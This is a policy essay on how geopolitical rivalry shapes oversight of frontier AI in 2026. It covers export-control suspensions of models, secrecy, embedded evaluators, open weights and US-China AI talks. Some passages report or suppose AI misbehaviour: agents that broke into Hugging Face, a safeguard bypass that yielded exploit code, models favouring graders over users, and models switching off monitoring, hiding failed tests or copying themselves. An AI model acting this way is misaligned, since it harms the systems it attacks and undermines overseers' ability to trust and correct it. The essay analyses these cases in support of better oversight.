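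News from the same day gave the critics a good example of how internal monitoring fails when managers overrule staff who raise an alarm. Basu writes that, while OpenAI's chief executive was presenting new products, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed insiders' safety concerns months before the first break-ins by its models. A board committee in direct contact with the safety staff might have helped. Whether the Accord produces such committees depends on the same executives, although its text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

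### The model suspensions of June and July 2026

Officials had already shown that they could stop a release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off access for everybody.

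OpenAI's turn came two weeks later, when the administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of restriction | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| Legal form | Export licence requirement | Request to the company |
| Who had access | At first nobody; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 26 June | About 20 vetted partners |
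| End of restriction | 30 June, with access back on 1 July | 7 July, with general release on 9 July |
| Main concern | A way around safeguards against hacking | Hacking abilities |

The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, differ in price and performance and look like an ordinary product range. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that all three initially went only to organisations the government had approved. Some accounts make these restrictions sound more elaborate than they were. Nolan (2026), for example, writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had to split the model into restricted tiers.

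#### Legal basis

The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

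It isn't clear that the law applies that broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from everywhere. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model itself, much as a cloud computing customer doesn't receive the provider's software.

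The government could reply that foreign users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that the same rules exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the original code from it. If being able to recover the code doesn't make a program an export, distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers one either. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face, but wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

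OpenAI agreed to the Trump administration's request to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so no such question arose. Altman told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse while the order against Anthropic was still in force.

#### Criteria

Neither company was shown a published standard that its model had failed. The immediate cause of the order against Anthropic was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The White House reportedly worried about China gaining such abilities, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic export controls chill U.S. AI industry* (2026).

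The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Sacks described it as making a "cyber weapon" operable, and said the administration had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from Moonshot.

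Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others can easily check the Kimi result. If it is right, a Chinese model could already provide everything in Amazon's report that the order kept from China. Officials could still reasonably have feared that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others, since the same underlying model could do much more as Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

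Anthropic then began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. It would measure how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The bypass Amazon found would score low for added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. If both sides had agreed on such a scale by June, they could have discussed how serious the bypass was instead of whether to trust each other.

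#### Misuse or alignment

In both cases officials were trying to prevent misuse. They wanted to know whether hostile people could use the models to attack computer systems, not whether the models themselves were aligned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did use the word "alignment" when he lifted the controls, but he seems to have meant agreement among government agencies. His full phrase, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was "alignment across the US Government". Fortune (2026), however, took him to mean alignment with American interests.

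The terms for lifting the controls reflect the same priorities and don't include testing a model's goals. Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, share information about bypasses and misuse, put staff and compute into joint research, and help write a common industry standard.

The limits of this approach became obvious within weeks. Two models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in in July: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July after CAISI had tested it, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Reviewing who may safely use a model does little to prevent a failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's, and restrictions on releases don't apply to the research model.

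Still, alignment testers could use much of what the government gained, since they lack early access, technical staff from the developer and spare compute. The government has also now shown that it can get a model withdrawn in an evening. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman calling the government's technical capabilities "impressive" and crediting the talks with "many changes" to the release, which is some evidence that review by officials can be more than a formality.

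Security controls can also hinder safety work. Rozenshtein warns that the ban on foreign employees could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The order's wording would also have covered foreign staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* adds that American security professionals lost a tool for defending their systems.

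OpenAI opposes making government previews permanent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*, while Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent process and technical standards. Such a law would also be better for alignment oversight, because officials with complete discretion over which models to block could choose to ignore a misaligned one.

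### The state as a military customer

Anthropic had another reason to distrust the government's motives in June. Its Claude models were already running on the Defense Department's classified networks when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In his strategy memo, he also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, a trade-off that few official documents state so openly.

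Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department replied that it had no plans to break the law and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. The objection to a veto has some merit, because elected governments answer to voters for how they use force and Anthropic doesn't. But a manufacturer also has good reason not to sell its product for a use in which it thinks the product will fail.

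Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he was labelling the company a "supply chain risk". The label is mainly meant to keep military systems free of suppliers that foreign adversaries could sabotage, and it threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. It said its contract contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If true, this suggests the dispute was partly about who would decide when the limits applied, or about Anthropic itself.

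Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel version of the label under a different law. Rozenshtein, who calls the label "legally dubious", wrote in mid-June that the company was still fighting it in court. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 that month, Hegseth celebrated and said the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever".

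The dispute was about how the military may use a model rather than about alignment testing, so its effect on oversight is indirect. A developer whose own tests show that a model is unreliable may have to refuse a powerful customer, and Anthropic's treatment shows how damaging that can be, especially when a competitor is ready to take over the contract. Other companies might therefore avoid running such tests.

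### China's rules before release

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes general-purpose chatbots.

A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, among them threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit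 stops developers from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

These checks serve the Chinese government's idea of security, which puts control of political speech first. They test a model's answers, so a misaligned model could pass by giving acceptable ones. The 2024 document urges developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it includes no test for any of these. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the loss of human control at greater length, but it is guidance, and as of late 2025 no national rule required developers to test for loss of control before releasing a model.

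DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot came within months of the American frontier while working under China's mandatory pre-release review, a requirement American companies have never faced. The review probably slowed some releases, and months of required alignment testing would be a greater burden. But the Chinese companies' progress makes it hard to claim that any binding check before release would give China the lead.

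The Interim Measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run an unreleased model, like the one that helped break into Hugging Face, without submitting it for this review.

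## Secrecy and outside access to advanced models

Rules for unreleased models work only if someone outside the company can find out what those models do. Rivalry between states gives companies and governments reasons to prevent this, because much of the information an overseer needs is also information a rival state might want to steal.

The most valuable target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Training methods are less useful to a thief who lacks compute, but they are harder to guard because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Knowing what a rival's model can do is also valuable, because it shows which research is worth copying and how urgent it is to catch up.

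Preventing theft delays an adversary by only a limited amount. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats theft, distillation, foreign releases and independent development as separate routes to an equivalent model, assigns each an annual success rate, and adds the rates. In the paper's illustrative figures, a sophisticated adversary's total is 0.95 a year, or an average wait of about 13 months. If theft made up 0.3 of that total, perfect protection against it would lengthen the wait to about 18 months.

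### What outsiders lose

Companies no longer publish much about how they train their best models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Keeping methods secret can make outside oversight harder. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) says that The Information reported in September 2026 on a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and on concerns about the company's ability to monitor it. Researchers who don't know the technique can't judge whether those concerns are justified.

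Outsiders also can't repeat a company's measurements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

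The public learned of this difference only because METR had access, and the public must still take most of the analysis on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers".

Companies also hide their models' reasoning, partly to make the models harder to copy. OpenAI has withheld the raw reasoning of its hosted models from users since September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. A rival can learn more from a model's worked solutions than from its answers alone, so hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder. For safety, OpenAI also wanted to leave the reasoning untrained so that it could monitor it, and didn't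 want customers to see the unfiltered text.

Withholding a model's raw reasoning mainly hurts researchers who have no agreement with the company. A researcher studying deception wants to know whether a model considered lying, and a polished summary may leave that out. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, had to negotiate for raw reasoning from "a handful of OpenAI models", according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Evaluators who already have access are less affected. METR left some longer extracts of reasoning out of its public evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, but METR's Lucas Sato said none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

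Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to check, because outsiders may not know the models exist. OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to IM1, an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, according to Commey. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model inside a company could start running unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor, long before any pre-release test.

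When documents are secret, outsiders depend more on staff who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's independent inquiry. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

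Neither side has published enough for outsiders to decide who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff saw the colleague who dealt with the outside investigators lose his job without a written explanation. In a joint letter, the three wrote that current employees were "afraid to speak".

There is no evidence that a government ordered the secrecy in any of these cases. Anthropic's phrase "other AI developers" covers American competitors such as OpenAI as well as Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. Fear of Chinese copying probably adds to the secrecy, but commercial competition could explain most of it.

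### Security as a safety measure

Some secrecy protects the public by making models harder to steal. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, block dangerous customers, correct faults and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and may not know about faults the developer has found.

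The same defences help against a misaligned model. If staff need several people's approval to copy the weights out of the building, so does an AI agent that has taken over a staff account. OpenAI spent much of its summer pause on work of this kind. After the break-in, it shut IM1 down, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, according to Nolan. This made the model safer to keep but harder to study.

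Theft of model weights would also shrink the leader's margin over its rivals, and Anthropic's promises to delay dangerous models depend on that margin. So a laboratory that cares about alignment has good reason to guard its weights, limit access to them and screen the people who have it.

These arguments support protecting weights, code and instructions for getting around safeguards, but they don't justify hiding how often a model deceived its testers. An evaluator can read transcripts on a locked-down computer in the company's office without being able to copy the model. Each additional person with access adds some risk, but companies already accept that risk for their own researchers.

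### Information for building and information for judging

A sensible policy would withhold information that helps rivals build models and release information that helps outsiders evaluate them. Some documents are easier to sort this way than others.

A training recipe that lists the data, the order of the training stages and the rewards for each task could save a rival months of failed experiments. Most of it is of little use for judging whether the finished model is safe, but the rewards matter a great deal to an evaluator who wants to know whether training encouraged deception. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour satisfying the grader over doing what users ask, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An outsider who sees only the finished model can't trace a change like that.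 The recipe should stay secret from the public, but some evaluators need to read parts of it.

A company can report deceptive behaviour without giving competitors much help. If it found that its model concealed a failed test from users in three trials out of 100, that figure would help customers, legislators and other laboratories, but it would be of almost no use to anyone building a competing model. The transcripts behind the figure are more sensitive because they may contain reasoning worth copying or a working attack. A report of a dangerous new ability may also reveal how advanced the laboratory's work is, which, in the formal model of safety warnings, can make a competitor speed up.

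The distinction therefore works better for conclusions than for evidence. METR's study of Anthropic is a difficult case because the speed of AI-assisted research is central to the risk, and details of how Anthropic achieves that speed would help any competitor. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted much of the supporting evidence. That may be a fair compromise, but readers can't check whether the redactions went further than necessary.

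An outside reviewer who reads the unredacted version of a report can check whether the redactions are justified. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic extended this approach by bringing six METR employees into its offices. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

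METR soon used that freedom. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can publicly disagree with its host, at least on a point that doesn't require the company to stop anything.

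Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and the terms are narrower than that promise. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in more detail, and these can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

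| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training versions, training data and monitoring systems | A few models with raw reasoning, including at least one internal-only model |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
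| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | How redactions and other limits affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it found that an unreleased model like IM1 was deceiving its supervisors, it would tell the committee but couldn't tell the public.

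Apollo Research accepted an unusual condition that it can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo Research would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

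Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October firings, that rule could discourage the employees with the most to say from contacting Apollo.

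OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. A short pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

Access alone also doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a dangerous project. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

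### If governments classify the work

Both companies give evaluators access voluntarily, and a contract with a company can't override a secrecy law. If the US government classified frontier AI research, evaluators would need security clearances, which it could refuse or revoke. Foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute might lose access altogether, as they could have under the June order against Anthropic.

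Classification would also endanger the evaluators' right to say that redactions affected their conclusions. METR can now tell the public that it saw important evidence it can't discuss. Under classification, the existence of that evidence might also be secret, and a researcher who mentioned it could face prosecution instead of a contract dispute. The government has taken a small step in this direction by classifying the threshold for its voluntary tests, but it has not classified the models or the research.

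Classified work can still get competent review. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, review each other's designs in secret. A similar system could find technical faults in an AI model, and its reviewers might see more than METR does now. But they would work for the government that wanted the model quickly. If officials decided to accept a greater risk of misalignment to stay ahead of China, as Hegseth told the Defense Department to do in his January memo, the reviewers could object internally but couldn't warn anyone else.

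### Openly released weights

The opposite policy is to publish a model's weights, which gives up protection against theft because anyone can have a copy. Whether this is wise depends partly on who would have obtained an equivalent model anyway.

Commey compares defenders, such as software maintainers, who mostly can't steal or copy models, with adversaries who can. If a group obtains substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). The paper uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so after a year 39 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute. At these rates, withholding the model delays the defenders more, and if the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds more to the defenders' abilities.

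This doesn't settle whether to release the model, because casual criminals, who can't get such a model any other way, would gain almost its full capability, and nobody could recall the copies. A compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. With the paper's baseline figures, a defender given a one-year head start has a 70 percent chance of putting its protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute. If the defender is slow and the adversary is quick, the chance can fall to 11 percent.

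Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, permanently restricted access in 18 percent, and open weights with few safeguards in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody has measured the inputs. When Commey widened the input ranges, the share for restricted access rose to 32 percent, nearly equal to the 33 percent for open weights with safeguards. The model is most useful for showing what people who claim that secrecy gains time would have to measure.

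It also deals mainly with misuse. Open weights help alignment oversight by letting researchers work without the developer's permission or goodwill. They can test a model for months, read all its reasoning, examine its internals, and repeat another team's experiment on an identical copy.

Hugging Face benefited from having access to an open model after the July break-in. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by OpenAI's agents, which had carried out the attack, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the job on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The case doesn't show how much longer the work would have taken without it, and Commey notes that a developer could also offer responders an emergency mode.

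However, the developer can't oversee much of what happens after release, including how people use the copies and whether a model behaves badly on someone else's computer. If researchers discover a year later that the model deceives its users, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies will keep running.

Open release gives outsiders only a partial view of a model. The weights don't reveal the training data or the rewards used in training, and a company can use a model internally for months before publishing it. Small research groups may be unable to run the largest open models; Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its Kimi K3. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by several months, so researchers who rely on open models may miss problems that appear only in the most advanced systems.

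Rivalry between states sometimes favours openness over secrecy. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. Each government wants other countries to build on its technology. Neither can control the spread of open models, because Chinese rules don't let Beijing recall copies held abroad and American chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

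## Talks and shared safety work between rival states

People in rival countries have to talk to learn what went wrong in training each other's models or what companies' unreleased models do, because researchers can't learn either from open models. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

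### What one country can't supply alone

American and Chinese laboratories train their models in similar ways, so a fault that appears in one country may well appear in the other. If a Chinese company found that its agents had learned to switch off their own monitoring during long programming jobs, American developers could learn what to look for from a one-page warning.

Common tests would let each country use the other's results. An American official who reads that a Chinese model passed a test for deception can't tell how hard the test was, or how much effort the testers put into provoking bad behaviour. A shared test with shared rules would settle both points. It would also help testers check behaviour in both languages, since a model that behaves well in English may behave differently in Chinese.

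Rival states have shared safety methods before. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recall in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons because an accidental explosion could have started a war. A reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself without human approval might be worth sharing with a rival for the same reason.

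Cooperation can also give each side reason to believe that the other is being careful. States in a coordination game need that assurance before they hold back, and they can't get it by studying their own laboratories.

### How safety work can help a rival

Some AI safety techniques also make models more useful, whereas the locks on nuclear weapons didn't make the weapons more powerful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model with rewards based on people's ratings of its answers. This reduces harmful answers and makes the model better at following instructions, which customers pay for.

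Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about any joint project between rivals:

- Could it make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways?
- Could it help the rival more than oneself? Telling a model to "think step by step" is a way to bring out its full ability in a test, and it also improves the model's performance in ordinary use.
- Could it expose secrets from outside AI? People who test whether a model could attack a country's infrastructure may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
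- Could it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both sides will rely on?

They put these questions to four areas of work. Verification means methods for confirming a claim, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are the methods for testing models. The paper rates the risks as follows:

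| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

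Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. For verification, the two sides can agree beforehand on what a method will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, limited how much detail cameras could capture on observation flights. Evaluations are riskier because joint testing can mean letting the rival use the model, and tests of a model's ability to hack or help make weapons draw on knowledge that governments guard.

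The ratings are the judgment of 22 researchers, all at Western institutions, and a Chinese team might worry about different things, such as hidden flaws in American hardware. The paper also compares only risks and leaves the benefits for later work. That omission matters a great deal for alignment. Protocols are safe to share because they contain little that is new, but writing down current practice would not solve the hardest problem, which is that nobody yet has a test that can establish what a model's goals are. The ranking is a good guide to where nervous governments could start, but a much weaker guide to where cooperation would do the most good.

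The risk also varies within each area. For example, rivals could jointly develop a test of whether a model lies to its users without sharing weapons secrets. Each could then run the test on its own models without giving the other access to them, though each would still have to trust the results the other reported.

Scientists already share a good deal without their governments' help. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research. But much of the important work now happens inside companies that publish little, so university researchers don't have it to share.

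### The AI summits

Serious government efforts began at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration stating that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature". The summit also led to a scientific report on AI safety, headed by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, again including the United States and China, contributed to the interim version, published in May 2024.

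That month, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul, this time without China. The summit's more useful result was a set of commitments by AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI, to publish frameworks for identifying and managing severe risks. A Chinese government think tank later persuaded 17 companies to sign similar voluntary commitments.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states endorse the same goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Between rivals, the Bletchley and Seoul summits produced mainly coordination. Collaboration took place among friendly states. The American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and a network of such institutes, which China had not joined, piloted joint testing.

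Coordination became harder in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China and about 60 other countries signed. Vice President Vance used his speech there to attack excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. The series began as the AI Safety Summit, but by then it had become the AI Impact Summit and focused much more on economic development. The summits have continued to bring rival states together, but they have never required any of them to test a model or report an accident.

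### Scientists and the United Nations

Unofficial talks can be more specific because the participants don't commit their governments to anything. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023, among them Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At a later meeting in Venice, they recommended research on verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and his co-authors, including Bengio, later favoured.

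It is hard to show that these meetings have changed any government's policy. But through them, people on both sides get to know each other and agree on what the dangers are, and officials can call on these people when formal talks begin.

Countries that build no frontier models can take part in international talks on AI through the United Nations. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended an international scientific panel, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created one with 40 members, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises research for governments. It has no right to inspect laboratories, and its mandate excludes military AI.

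The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed UN Security Council ambassadors on the risks of AI on 23 September 2026. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called that week for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of threats. American and Chinese officials were already discussing such a channel by then.

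### The US-China talks of September 2026

Under President Biden, the US and China discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi revived the idea of an official dialogue but didn't formalise it. Specialists disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. A hopeful account from Fudan University (2026) described the summit as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

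On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Twelve days earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, an accusation China called groundless. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent announced a dialogue on AI and an American proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the alert system would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was mainly about trade and mentioned AI in one sentence at the end.

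Xi arrived in Washington three days later. The summit confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, but the governments described them differently. The American wording in the table comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

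| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term. The name may only reflect Trump's taste, but an official who read it in its usual sense could conclude that the channel didn't yet apply to any AI system. Because the channel is meant for emergencies, its terms should rule out that reading.

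Neither text mentions joint research, common tests or limits on development. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though a Beijing analyst it quoted saw value in the move from personal diplomacy to working-level contact.

During the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Within days of Xi's departure, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2 October 2026) and turned instead to the voluntary accord with six American companies.

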